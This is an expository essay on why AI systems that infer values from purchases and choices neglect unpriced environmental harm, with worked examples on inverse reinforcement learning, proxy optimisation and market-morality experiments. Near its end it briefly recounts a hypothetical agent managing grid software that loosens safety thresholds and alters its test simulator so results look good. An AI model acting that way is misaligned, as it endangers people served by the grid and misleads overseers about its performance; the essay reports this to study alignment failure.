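# Why AI systems that learn values from market choices inherit unpriced environmental harm

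## Learning values from choices, and the costs that prices leave out

Value learning means inferring what people want or value from data about them, so that an AI system can act on it. Much of that data records choices, such as what people bought, what they clicked on or what an official decided. When a delivery driver buys 50 litres of diesel, the driver pays the pump price, but people who had no part in the sale breathe the exhaust as the van burns the fuel in city traffic. *Underpriced and Overused* (Black, Celniak and colleagues, 2025), a staff working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates that a litre of road diesel does about 90 cents of damage through local air pollution, on average across the countries it compares, nearly all of it from early deaths. Damage to the climate adds a little over 20 cents. At those rates, burning 50 litres does about $45 of harm to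 people's health and another $11 or $12 through the climate, though a newish van probably does less because the average includes heavy lorries. Most of these countries tax diesel, which covers part of the damage, but Indonesia, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia sell it for less than it costs to supply.

A machine could learn quite a lot about a driver by watching him buy fuel. The trip was worth at least the price of the fuel to him, and a year of purchases would show how far he will go out of his way for a cheaper pump. But the machine could learn next to nothing about how much the lungs of strangers who breathe his exhaust matter, to him or to anyone else, because he paid the same price whoever breathed it.

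The thesis is that an AI system inferring values from what people buy, click on or decide in public office will learn little about harms those people did not have to pay for. If the system treats the inferred values as complete, it will neglect those harms when it acts.

### From a record of choices to a reward function

A revealed preference is one inferred from what someone chooses, not from what they say. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, traces the notion to the economist Paul Samuelson. If a shopper buys tea instead of coffee, an observer can infer that she prefers the tea, but only if the coffee was available at a price she could afford.

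Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) extends this from single choices to long sequences. Its input is a record of situations and what someone did in each. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II (2026)* gives the example of a marketing analyst who wants to infer customers' preferences from their purchase histories and coupon redemptions, to predict how they will respond to a new offer. The analyst assumes that each customer tries to get as much reward as possible over time, with later reward counting somewhat less than present reward, given what the customer believes about the consequences of each action. The analyst then uses IRL to search for a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every action in every situation, that would explain the observed behaviour.

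Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2000. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the method is appealing because, for many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward down. It is easy to do for chess, where a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, but not for cleaning a table. Once IRL has produced a reward function, a system can optimise it in situations that the log never contained, which it could not do by simply imitating the log.

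Economists had been doing nearly the same thing for decades under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and the two fields share much of their mathematics. Both have to deal with the fact that people in the same situation choose differently. The economists' answer is to suppose that each option carries, besides its reward, a private shock of liking or disliking that the chooser feels and the observer cannot see. If the shocks follow one convenient distribution (the Gumbel, or extreme value, distribution), the probability of each choice has an exact formula, the logit rule, which machine learning knows as softmax:

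P(option) = exp(reward of that option) / sum of exp(reward) over all the options

The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(reward), with reward measured in units of the typical size of the shocks. When a choice has later consequences, "reward" includes the discounted value of whatever follows. Suppose a driver is choosing between two petrol stations. If their rewards are equal, he stops at each half the time. If the first is better by one unit, he picks it 73% of the time, and if it is better by two units, 88%. An observer can use the formula in reverse to infer a gap of one unit from the 73%. The observer can infer only differences between rewards, because adding the same number to every option's reward doesn't change the probabilities.

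A preference model does the same job with comparisons. Its data are pairs of options, each pair marked with the one that somebody favoured: the better of two chatbot answers according to a paid rater, or the listing that a shopper clicked on instead of its neighbour. The usual choice of formula, the Bradley-Terry model, is the logit rule with two options:

P(A over B) = exp(reward of A) / [exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)]

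Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. It can therefore turn either a purchase log or a set of ratings into a scoring function, the learned reward, which a system can then maximise.

Economists and engineers tend to use such a function differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes an inference culture, which focuses on estimating what people are after, and a control culture, which typically takes the objective as given and computes the best policy for it. Rawat and Rust report a Danish example of the economists' approach. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from the cars they bought and traded, then simulated a lower tax on new cars together with a higher tax on fuel. The change could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon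 dioxide emissions. The researchers treated emissions as a separate result, so they didn't need to find them in the buyers' preferences. A system that takes the estimated preferences as its goal has no separate measure of emissions unless somebody adds one.

### Costs outside the price

Economists call the harm from the van's exhaust an externality, which is a cost (sometimes a benefit) that falls on someone outside a transaction and is not in its price. The private cost of a litre of diesel is what it takes to produce and deliver it, roughly 80 cents in the IMF paper's comparison. The social cost is the private cost plus the external cost, and it comes to nearly $2 with air pollution and climate damage included, not counting congestion and accidents. A Pigouvian tax, named after the British economist Arthur Pigou, charges the buyer the external cost, here about $1.10 a litre, so that the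 buyer pays the full social cost. Even a driver who doesn't care about the harm to others then buys less diesel, because it is more expensive.

Black and colleagues estimate that in 2024 the world undercharged for fossil fuels by $6.7 trillion, or 5.8% of global output, on top of $725 billion in subsidies that held prices below the cost of supply. They call the larger sum an "implicit subsidy", although governments don't pay it out, and accept that readers may prefer to call it underpriced environmental cost. About three quarters of it is air pollution and climate damage. The rest is congestion, accidents and road damage, plus some forgone consumption tax, which is not a harm to health or the environment.

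The total depends on some contestable inputs, including a figure of $85 for the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide and the value put on the risk of death, which the paper sets lower in poorer countries. That lower value is why the estimated pollution damage from India's coal is fairly modest, even though India has high emission rates and many people exposed to them. Counting deaths instead would rank the countries differently.

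IPBES (2024), the intergovernmental biodiversity assessment body, gives a broader estimate, putting the unaccounted-for costs of current approaches to economic activity at a minimum of $10–25 trillion a year. According to Down To Earth's *IPBES Nexus Report*, the sum reflects effects on biodiversity, water, health and climate, including those of food production. Deccan Herald describes it as the externalities of the fossil fuel, agriculture and fisheries sectors. Both this estimate and the IMF paper's therefore include fossil fuels, so adding the two would count them twice. The wide range reflects how much less agreement there is on the value of a unit of damage to nature than on that of a tonne of carbon.

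Even carbon, the easiest of these harms to price, mostly goes unpriced. The World Bank (2026) counted 87 carbon pricing policies in force, covering just over 29% of global greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. That price is about a quarter of the damage figure in the IMF paper. The World Bank's count of direct carbon prices excludes ordinary fuel taxes, which also discourage some burning, so these figures somewhat overstate the gap. The gap is still large, and it affects the purchase records a machine would learn from.

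### Earlier versions of the argument

Gabriel (2020) made parts of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a philosopher's survey of what AI systems might be aligned with. The survey considers revealed preferences as one of six candidates, alongside instructions, intentions, informed preferences, interests and values. One of his practical objections to revealed preferences is that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward that penalises exhaust and one that ignores it may therefore explain the same record of choices equally well. Rawat and Rust list this as a basic difficulty for both economists and computer scientists. Gabriel also objects that choices give reliable information only about situations people actually meet, and emergencies, where a good deal may be at stake, are rare.

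His other objections are moral. People choose things that harm themselves, out of ignorance, addiction or steep discounting of the future. Economists use the term "internality" for harm to oneself that one overlooks when choosing. Some people want to restrict what others do in private, or to see them fail. People who have had very little learn to expect very little, a point he takes from the economist Amartya Sen, so their choices understate what they are owed. Asking what people would want if they were rational and well informed would not be enough, because, as Hume held, a person can be both and still want to do harm.

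Most of these moral objections find some fault in the preferences themselves, but the van driver's preferences need not be at fault. He may hate polluting a neighbourhood's air and vote for whoever promises to clean it up, and he will still buy diesel because his van runs on nothing else. Gabriel comes closer to this case when he discusses values rather than preferences. He writes that markets miss or badly distort the value of many things, including the environment. He sees an advantage in aligning AI with values because this approach can include the natural world, animals and people not yet born. The thesis adds that concern for these things can be real and widespread yet leave hardly any trace in data on what people buy.

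*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effects on other people, from social alignment, in which it pursues society's goals and takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which in the paper's usage arise whenever a system affects people who have not agreed to it and are not compensated.

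Korinek and Balwit use two versions of a story to show the difference between direct and social alignment. In both, Mark builds a recommendation model for a social network to maximise user engagement, and it increases political polarisation. In the first version, Mark finds out and carries on. Korinek and Balwit class this as a failure of social alignment because the system did what its operator wanted but harmed society. In the second, Mark is dismayed. This is a failure of direct alignment because he cared about polarisation but gave the system a goal too narrow to include it. A better method of finding out what Mark wants would help only in the second version, even though the model and the damage are the same in both.

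Korinek and Balwit describe IRL as a way to learn the goals of a system's principal, meaning whoever the system acts for. It is a tool for direct alignment, and it may work very well for that purpose. A routing system that learned a delivery firm's preferences perfectly would learn to save the firm's time and fuel, and would send vans past a school if that was quicker. It would not learn the preferences of the people at the school, because they are not the principal and their choices are not in the log. Korinek and Balwit ask only that a socially aligned system weigh harm to others against the benefits, not that it reduce every externality to zero. They accept that a system that displaces some jobs may be well worth having.

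### The case for learning from choices

Choices should not be the only evidence of what people value, but they are useful evidence because the chooser gives something up. Anyone can tell a survey that they would pay double for clean fuel, but the driver who pays at the pump gives up the money. Li points to a literature going back to the 1930s on the gap between what people say and what they do. But choices can also be misleading. As she notes, people's circumstances may keep them from acting on values they hold, and in one pair of experiments about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference cannot accommodate.

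Data on people's choices is also plentiful. Gabriel grants that revealed preferences rely on data an AI system can get, that they could help it respond to people in real time, and that welfare economists have studied them closely. No survey could match the volume of a retailer's sales records, which shoppers produce without being asked.

Probably the most important advantage of learning from choices is political, because the designer does not have to decide what is good for people. Every alternative gives somebody more discretion. Gabriel observes that a designer who wants to work with informed preferences must pass the observed ones through a corrective filter. Somebody has to build that filter. Korinek and Balwit add that a well-meaning operator who tries to serve society's preferences but misreads them becomes a "dictator" unless some democratic process can correct him.

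This is a good reason for deference when the chooser bears the consequences. If a shopper prefers the tea, a designer who overrules her needs an excellent reason and may be open to the charge of paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. The reason is much weaker when someone else bears the consequences. A driver's purchase is good evidence of what diesel is worth to the driver, but the people who breathe the exhaust made no choice that the machine could observe, so deferring to the sales record does not defer to them. Gabriel asks what data an AI system should extract its conception of values from, and who should decide. A designer who trains only on sales records is answering those questions, even while deferring to buyers' choices.

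## Why the harm drops out of the learned values

Suppose 1,000 identical people can each buy as much as they like of a polluting product. To a buyer who already has q units, one more is worth 10 − q (its marginal benefit), so each unit is worth less than the one before. Each unit costs her 2 and does harm worth 3 in the same money. The harm falls evenly on all 1,000 people, so each person, including the buyer, bears 0.003.

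A buyer who counts only her own costs keeps buying until one more unit is worth exactly what it costs her:

10 − q = 2 + 0.003, so q = 7.997

That is 8 units, near enough. If the 1,000 people had to choose one quantity for everybody, they would count the whole harm, because somebody among them bears every bit of it:

10 − q = 2 + 3, so q = 5

At 8 units, a person gets 48 of benefit, pays 16 and suffers 24 of harm, which leaves her with 8. At 5 units she would get 37.5, pay 10 and suffer 15, which leaves 12.5. Buying separately therefore costs each of them about 4.5, over a third of what they could have had. No single buyer can do much about this, because her own purchases cause only 0.024 of the 24 she suffers. (Free riding on public goods has the same structure, with a benefit in place of a harm.)

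Now suppose an observer uses IRL to explain the purchases, with a reward of this form:

reward of a purchase = benefit − price − w × harm that the purchase does

The harm weight w is the amount by which the learned reward falls for each unit of harm. A reward that counted everybody equally would have w = 1. These purchases imply w = 0.001, because the buyer acts as if 3 units of harm were a loss of only 0.003. Even that small weight reflects concern for her own lungs, and she gives no weight to harm to other people. The observer has inferred her weight correctly, and it would predict next month's sales very well, but it is a terrible guide to how much the harm matters.

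The other 23.976 of harm she suffers comes from her neighbours' purchases and is the same whichever option she picks, so it drops out of the reward differences an observer can infer. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for an observer who tries to recover a reward by watching several experts who share it but act in different environments. If the environment contains a variable that evolves independently of what the expert does, such as the weather or the stock market, no number of experts is enough. For one buyer in a large city, other people's exhaust is very nearly such a variable.

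### Three ways to get the weight wrong

The learned weight on harm may not even reach 0.001, because often nobody has recorded the harm. A reward function can only score the features it has access to. A retailer's log is likely to have columns for price, brand and date but none for soot, so the weight on soot is zero by construction.

Designers have a good reason to keep the list of features short. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward is easier to identify when it can draw on fewer features, and the result is also easier to interpret. But that reward is unique only among rewards built from the chosen features. A designer could confirm that the data identify a single reward and still have one with no feature for soot. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes how features go missing inside institutions. A user wants meaningful connection with other people, which a recommender system measures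 as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the market as quarterly revenue, by which point nobody is working with the user's original wish.

Even if the log records the harm, the learner has to detect a very faint signal. Suppose a shop sells two versions of the product at the same price, one with a harm of 3 and one with none. Under the logit rule, with random shocks of the typical size, a self-interested buyer picks the clean version 50.075% of the time. An observer would need about 1.8 million such choices to distinguish this from a coin toss with the usual statistical confidence. With less data, the estimate is mostly noise and may well have the wrong sign.

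A more misleading error occurs when the harm rises and falls with a private cost. Suppose a litre of fuel costs a driver 2 and causes 3 of harm. Drivers avoid long routes because they pay for the fuel. An observer who records routes and emissions, but not fuel bills, will attribute this behaviour to a dislike of emissions and fit a harm weight of 2/3. That weight reflects the price of fuel, so if the government subsidises fuel and a litre costs 1, the weight falls to 1/3 even though drivers care about emissions as much as before.

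Adding fuel bills to the data does not help if cost and harm still rise and fall together. Any weights a on money and w on harm that satisfy 2a + 3w = 2 fit equally well, including both the true pair (a = 1, w = 0) and a false pair that puts weight only on harm (a = 0, w = 2/3).

The false weight becomes a problem when cost and harm no longer rise and fall together. Suppose a modification to the engine saves 1 of fuel on each trip but adds 4 of harm in soot. If the system uses litres burned as its stand-in for emissions, it will classify the modification as green. If it measures emissions properly and has the weight of 2/3, it will reject the modification, which is the right decision for the wrong reason. Its decisions may not stay right once drivers adopt the modification and their choices enter the training data. An observer who still leaves out fuel bills will then fit a weight of −0.25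 to those choices, as if the drivers preferred more soot.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a small artificial world in which an agent can pass through a useful intermediate state on its way to a large reward. If the learned reward credits the intermediate state with even a twentieth of the large reward, an agent that maximises its average score stays in that state for good. This theorem is only an analogy for the emissions case, because it is about steps towards a goal, whereas low emissions are a by-product of thrift. But in both cases, a small error about why people do something becomes a large one when a system acts on it.

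### What prices can reveal

Varying the price shows how sensitive the buyer is to price, but not the value of the harm to others. At a price of 1 she takes 9 units, at 2 she takes 8, and at 5 she takes 5. With enough of these observations, one can recover her whole marginal benefit curve, 10 − q, and predict her response to any price. But the curve would look practically the same if each unit did no harm, or if it did 30 of harm.

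At a price of 5, the buyer chooses the quantity that is best for everybody, though she is no more considerate than before. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) describes revealed preference theory as the study of when purchases, together with prices and other market conditions, are consistent with payoff-maximising behaviour. These buyers' purchases would be consistent with it at every level of harm.

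The observer can learn about the harm only if the harm varies while the price stays fixed, and only if buyers care about it. Suppose a buyer gives harm to others a weight of 0.1. She buys 7.7 units instead of 8, will pay 0.3 extra for the clean version, and picks it about 57% of the time when the prices are equal. Around 180 choices would be enough to detect this preference. Choice data can therefore reveal concern for others when people act on it, and laboratory experiments can measure how much people care in a market.

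The trace appears only if the shop stocks a clean version, the buyer knows which one it is, and she thinks a single purchase is worth the trouble. She may also have views that no purchase can express, like a van driver who votes for cleaner air and still buys diesel. Suppose the 1,000 people vote on a rule that limits everybody to 5 units. Each of them would gain 4.5 from it, so even a completely selfish buyer would vote for it while still buying 8 units herself. Her choices are consistent because the vote decides about all 24 of harm, while her purchase decides only about her own 0.024.

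### The learner that keeps its prior

A good objection to this argument is that a competent learner should account for the fact that buyers bear only a thousandth of the harm, and so should not treat their purchases as a measure of what the harm is worth.

The reply is easiest to state for a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis (its prior) and revises them as data come in. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets up value learning in roughly this way. A human knows the reward, while a robot starts with only a prior over possible rewards and is rewarded according to the human's true reward. The robot therefore has an incentive to remain unsure where it has little evidence.

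Suppose the learner begins with even odds between two hypotheses: on reflection, people give harm to others full weight, or they give it none. Bayes' rule tells it how to revise the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(purchases if harm matters) / P(purchases if it does not)

If the learner correctly models people as buying based on their own costs whichever hypothesis is true, it predicts purchases of about 8 units in both cases. The fraction is then 1, so the odds stay even no matter how many purchases it observes.

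Another learner has the same prior and the same data but assumes that people buy according to everything they value. It predicts purchases of 5 units if harm matters and 8 if it does not. If purchases scatter around the predicted quantity with a standard deviation of 1, a single purchase of 8 moves the odds to 90 to 1 against harm mattering, and a second moves them to about 8,000 to 1. The learner becomes extremely confident that people are indifferent to the harm, even though their purchases provide no evidence either way.

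The reply is correct. A learner need not neglect harm just because it uses choice data, which is why the thesis covers only systems that treat the inferred values as complete. In this example, a well-informed learner might recover the right answer by adding up the weights. If each of 1,000 people gives the harm a weight of 0.001 because each bears a thousandth of it, the weights sum to 1. Economists value public goods by a similar sum. But the learner would have to estimate each weight to within a small fraction of a thousandth. It would also need to know how the harm is spread, which the sales log doesn't record, and everyone harmed would have to be a buyer who knows their own share of the harm.

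The reply also depends heavily on the prior, which somebody has to choose. Engineers often discourage large weights when they train a model, to stop it from fitting noise, and some common ways of doing this are equivalent to a prior centred on zero. A learner that keeps such a prior stays indifferent to harm that the market data don't price. It is also uncommon to carry the uncertainty forward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes the common practice of deriving a reward function from a preference model. This typically yields a single function, without a record of which parts of it the data supported. The training method won't supply the missing values by itself, because the mechanisms of preference-based training do not favour any particular value system, as *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) points out.

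AI systems would learn more about people's values from demonstrations meant to teach them. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a robot watches an expert cross a grid in which some squares are worth more than others. The expert heads for the best square, and the robot learns where that square is "but little else". A demonstrator who is trying to teach takes a route that also shows the other good squares, and the robot estimates the reward more accurately. Shoppers are more like the expert, since they rarely choose what to buy in order to teach a machine how much they value things like clean air.

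Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that better data can help only up to a point. They split a person's behaviour into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes any mistakes and biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. Buying 8 units therefore fits a selfish buyer who plans perfectly, a buyer who gives everybody's lungs full weight but wrongly believes that her own purchases do no damage, and a buyer who wants as much pollution as possible but is very bad at getting it.

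Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out degenerate ones, because some of these are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Another pairs the exact opposite of the true reward with a planner that gets everything backwards, and it is about as simple as the true explanation. So the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people want or how they go wrong, and cannot get these from the observations alone.

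This problem differs slightly from the one with the 1,000 buyers. Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish it from a milder ambiguity, which an observer can resolve by watching people in enough different environments. Rolland and colleagues give the exact condition for two environments to be enough, which is roughly that the same actions have sufficiently different effects in each. An observer can recover some of the missing information about harm this way, because a shop that stocks a clean version of a product is a different environment from one that doesn't, and a ballot is another. But more records of a person's shopping or voting will not show which of the two better expresses what she values.

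### Who makes no choices in the data

Everybody harmed in the example also buys the product, but in real markets many of those harmed do not. Children breathe exhaust but don't buy diesel. People not yet born will live with the carbon dioxide that today's vans emit, and other species lose habitat to goods they have no use for. Because none of them buy these products, there are no thousandths to add up for them.

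People can spend money on behalf of wild birds, for instance by giving to a nature reserve. These gifts are evidence of how much the donors care about the birds, up to what the donors can afford, but not of how much the birds have to lose. If a donor dislikes wading birds, the measured value of a marsh can fall even though nothing has changed for the birds that live there.

People with little money appear in the data, but their preferences count for less. Suppose two people with asthma would get the same relief from an air filter. One would pay 200 for it, while the other would pay only 20 because she has a family to feed. Market demand is weighted by purchasing power, so a learned reward measured in money will give the first person's breathing ten times the weight of the second's. If the poorer person lives beside the main road, a routing system that uses this reward could send traffic past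 her door and count the result as an improvement.

The learner could avoid this by not measuring reward in money, but it would then need a further assumption to set the scale of each person's rewards. Multiplying all of a person's rewards by ten changes none of her choices (if the planner adjusts to match), so her choices do not determine the scale. Armstrong and Mindermann call this ambiguity unproblematic because it does not change how she ranks the options. That is true for one person, but the ambiguity becomes a serious problem when a system has to trade her reward off against somebody else's, because the result then depends on the scale.

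In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that the useful question about an AI system is whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides. A system trained on purchases can serve its customers very well, in proportion to how much they spend, while harming other people.

### What happens when a system optimises the learned reward

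So far, the learned reward has only described people who were already polluting. But a system could also use it to improve how the product is made. It might find a process that, like the engine modification, saves 1 of private cost per unit and adds 4 of harm. Each unit would then cost the buyer 1 and do 7 of harm.

| Per person | Old process | New process |
|---|---|---|
| Units bought | 8 | 9 |
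| Benefit minus price (the learned reward) | 32 | 40.5 |
| Harm suffered | 24 | 63 |
| Welfare | 8 | −22.5 |

The figures in the table leave out the weight of 0.001, which would change the learned reward by less than 0.1. Measured by the learned reward, the system has improved outcomes by more than a quarter, but people would now be better off if nobody could buy the product. Even a perfectly enforced agreement to buy less would not make the new process as good as the old one. The best quantity for everyone to buy would be 2 units each, which would give each person a net benefit of only 2, compared with 12.5 under the old process.

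The system could have avoided this without an accurate harm weight. The process saves 1 and adds 4 of harm, so any weight above 0.25 is enough to reject it. The Bayesian learner that kept its even odds would use an average weight of 0.5, so it would reject the process. But a system with the weight of 0.001 accepts anything that adds less than 1,000 of harm for each 1 it saves.

It is fair to object that a profit-seeking manufacturer would have adopted the new process without AI, because the market had already failed to price the harm. But an AI system can search through many more processes than a team of engineers, so it will find more that save money while causing unpriced harm, and it will not reject any of them out of conscience, as an engineer occasionally might. People may also use a reward learned from purchases to make decisions that were not previously left to markets.

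*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens in general when a system optimises an incomplete objective. It describes the world by a list of attributes, each with a lowest possible level. People want more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. The system receives a proxy, an objective that includes only some of the attributes. Theorem 1 states that if the system optimises the proxy fully and settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level in that state.

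If the proxy leaves out clean air, the system reaches its final state only when the air is as dirty as it can get. Until then, it can raise its score by letting the air get slightly dirtier and spending the freed resources on something the proxy includes.

The theorem requires that such an exchange always be available. Under the old process there was none, because more pollution would have gained buyers nothing once they had 8 units, so the harm stopped at 24 a person. The new process offered an exchange, and a system that keeps finding new exchanges comes closer to the situation the theorem describes.

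Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that an attribute reaching its lowest level need not be a disaster. Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which it is. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or bad, and at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes people's true utility below any given level.

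They illustrate this with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. The designers give the system only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. An even split would give 5 of each attribute, or 20 in total. If no attribute could go below zero, the system would end with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two, or 14.1 in total.

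In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts Theorem 1 but finds the conditions of Theorem 2 too weak to show that optimisation makes things worse, because the lowest level of an attribute may not be very low. In his example, people care equally about happiness and beauty, and the system maximises only happiness. It ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. People who started with 3 of each are worse off, but people who started with 2 of each are slightly better off. He also finds the conditions too strong, since they exclude any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get.

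Neth replaces them with a condition he calls Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is now above its lowest level, and that every feasible state with the attribute at that level is worse than the present. If the condition holds, fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than they are today. The condition seems safe to assume for breathable air, since no quantity of cheap goods would make up for the worst air possible, but it is less obvious for litter. Neth also notes that these results concern the long run and don't show how soon the decline begins.

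He compares the missing attributes to parties absent from a bargain over limited resources, and the people by the main road are almost literally such parties.

So far, this section has covered harms that the proxy omits, but a proxy can also include a harm and give it too little weight, such as 0.001. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, extend the analysis to proxies that increase with every attribute but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. At least one proxy of this kind is maximized by serving as many meals as possible with no customer satisfaction.

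A state is efficient if no attribute can improve without another getting worse. When the possible states are bounded, any efficient state, however little people value it, can be reached by optimizing some proxy that includes all the right attributes. Including an attribute prevents pointless waste of it, because the system gives some up only in exchange for something else. But a sufficiently bad exchange rate can do nearly as much damage as leaving the attribute out.

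Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. For harms outside the price, the case of the 1,000 buyers gives some reason to think training would. Their purchases lead the learner to one particular wrong exchange rate, and do so more reliably as it gets more data.

Marklund and colleagues approach the same problem by asking how much information a safe objective would need. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold no higher than what a system acting without any knowledge could achieve. For objectives that score outcomes, they prove a lower bound on the information about people's true preferences that a very capable system's objective must contain to avoid catastrophe. The bound is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the system needs on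 its list in case the earlier ones can't be reached. For an AI agent that maintains software, they suggest this might be millions or billions of terabytes.

That figure can't be taken literally, because the proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome, or one cluster of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the others, and people generalise much better than that. But thinking in terms of information is still useful. If a purchase is equally likely however much harm to others matters, it contains no information about how much that harm matters, so a retailer with ten times as many such purchases is no closer to a safe objective.

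Marklund and colleagues also illustrate how an objective that looks sensible can fail. In their example, an agent manages the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the test results stay good. The agent need not intend any harm. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) likewise argues that optimising an incomplete proxy can be enough to cause failure, and adds that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps.

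### How laws and physical limits bound the damage

In the example, a buyer would not take more than 10 units even if they were free, and no process can save more than the unit cost of 2. These physical limits stop the damage from growing indefinitely, but they give little protection when the missing attribute can fall very low, as human health can.

The law can set a higher minimum by forbidding any process that does more than 3 of harm per unit. The system then has to keep the old process, and welfare stays at 8. Suppose instead that the law allows 5 of harm per unit, and the system can use the new process at half strength, which saves 0.5 per unit and adds 2 of harm. Buyers then take 8.5 units and welfare falls to about −6.4. This is better than −22.5, but welfare would still be higher without the product. Theorem 1 suggests that a capable system will tend to do as much harm as the law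 permits, so the limit has to be close to the right level. The law also has to cover each serious harm, including harms that became profitable only when the system found a new process.

Such limits have to be mandatory. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), a legal work, observes that the parties to a contract would set aside a default rule meant to protect third parties. Customers would do the same with an environmental setting they could switch off.

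Designers can also build limits into the system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a system holds every attribute missing from its proxy at its present level, and the proxy values the remaining ones correctly, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They concede that this is hard to arrange when the set of attributes is large and unknown, and someone would have to notice each one before the system could hold it steady. Marklund and colleagues show that restricting how hard a system optimises can help too. Under a mild condition, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation at which the system does better than one with no knowledge, however little information the designer can supply. They do not say how a designer would find that level, and a company whose learned reward is still rising has little reason to stop there.

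## Experiments on whether markets change how people treat third parties

This report has so far assumed that people's concern for others is fixed and that their purchases fail to show it. But markets might also weaken that concern. This would make a value learner's task harder, because it would have to account for both the harm that prices leave out and how much people would have cared if they had not been trading.

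### Mice, money and repetition

In 2013, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech reported in *Science* that people trading in a market are more willing to let a mouse die for money than people deciding alone. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) explain in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* that the mice were real surplus laboratory animals that would have died anyway, and that the experimenters bought and housed the ones participants saved. One group chose once between €10 and the life of a mouse, and 46% took the money. In another group, pairs bargained ten times over how to split €20, and a mouse died if they agreed. Of the 36 people in the seller's role, 72% were willing to accept €10 or less at least once.

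Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, object that Falk and Szech reversed the labels on their market and non-market groups. Most shoppers face a fixed price and decide whether to pay it, for instance when they choose between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate. The people deciding alone made the same kind of choice, whereas haggling over a known sum is rare in real markets. Breyer and Weimann also prefer to count the mice killed instead of the sellers willing to trade. By that count, the two groups hardly differ, at 45.9% and 47.7%.

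Falk and Szech answer that a deal needs two people, so if traders had kept the standards of people deciding alone, only about 21% of the mice (46% of 46%) would have died. Breyer and Weimann reply that this is too low, because someone who would settle for €5 can make a deal with someone who wants €15. The individual choices imply only that between 21% and 71% of random pairs could have reached a deal. The observed 47.7% is well inside that range, so the number of dead mice doesn't show whether standards fell.

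A third objection is that Falk and Szech changed several things at once. The market had two people deciding instead of one, a negotiated price, and ten rounds, of which only one counted for payment. They ran two control treatments, but each addressed only some of these differences.

Bartling and colleagues varied the number of rounds separately from whether there was a market. Students in Zurich could either split 20 Swiss francs with another person or have the experimenters donate 60 francs for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. In the market versions, both people bargained over the split. In the other versions, one person alone decided which splits to accept, and the other person received the rest. About 100 people made decisions in each version. The table shows the share who were willing at least once to give up the operation for 10 francs or less.

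| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left cell with the bottom right, as Falk and Szech did, reproduces their result, but most of the difference comes from repetition. This is partly because ten rounds give a person ten chances to lapse. But if each person's median choice is counted instead, the ten-round figures are still about 57% both with and without a market, well above 41%. Most participants in the ten-round individual version changed their minds between rounds, and their most generous choices were similar to those of people who decided only once. Bartling and colleagues tentatively suggest that this may be moral licensing, in which a generous choice makes people feel entitled to a selfish one later.

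Repetition matters for value learning even if markets have no effect of their own, because a sales log records repeated choices. Markets may also have a modest effect that the experiment did not detect, since groups of this size could easily miss a true difference of 10 percentage points. Bartling and colleagues say explicitly that they have not shown markets to be harmless.

### When the market sells a harmless version

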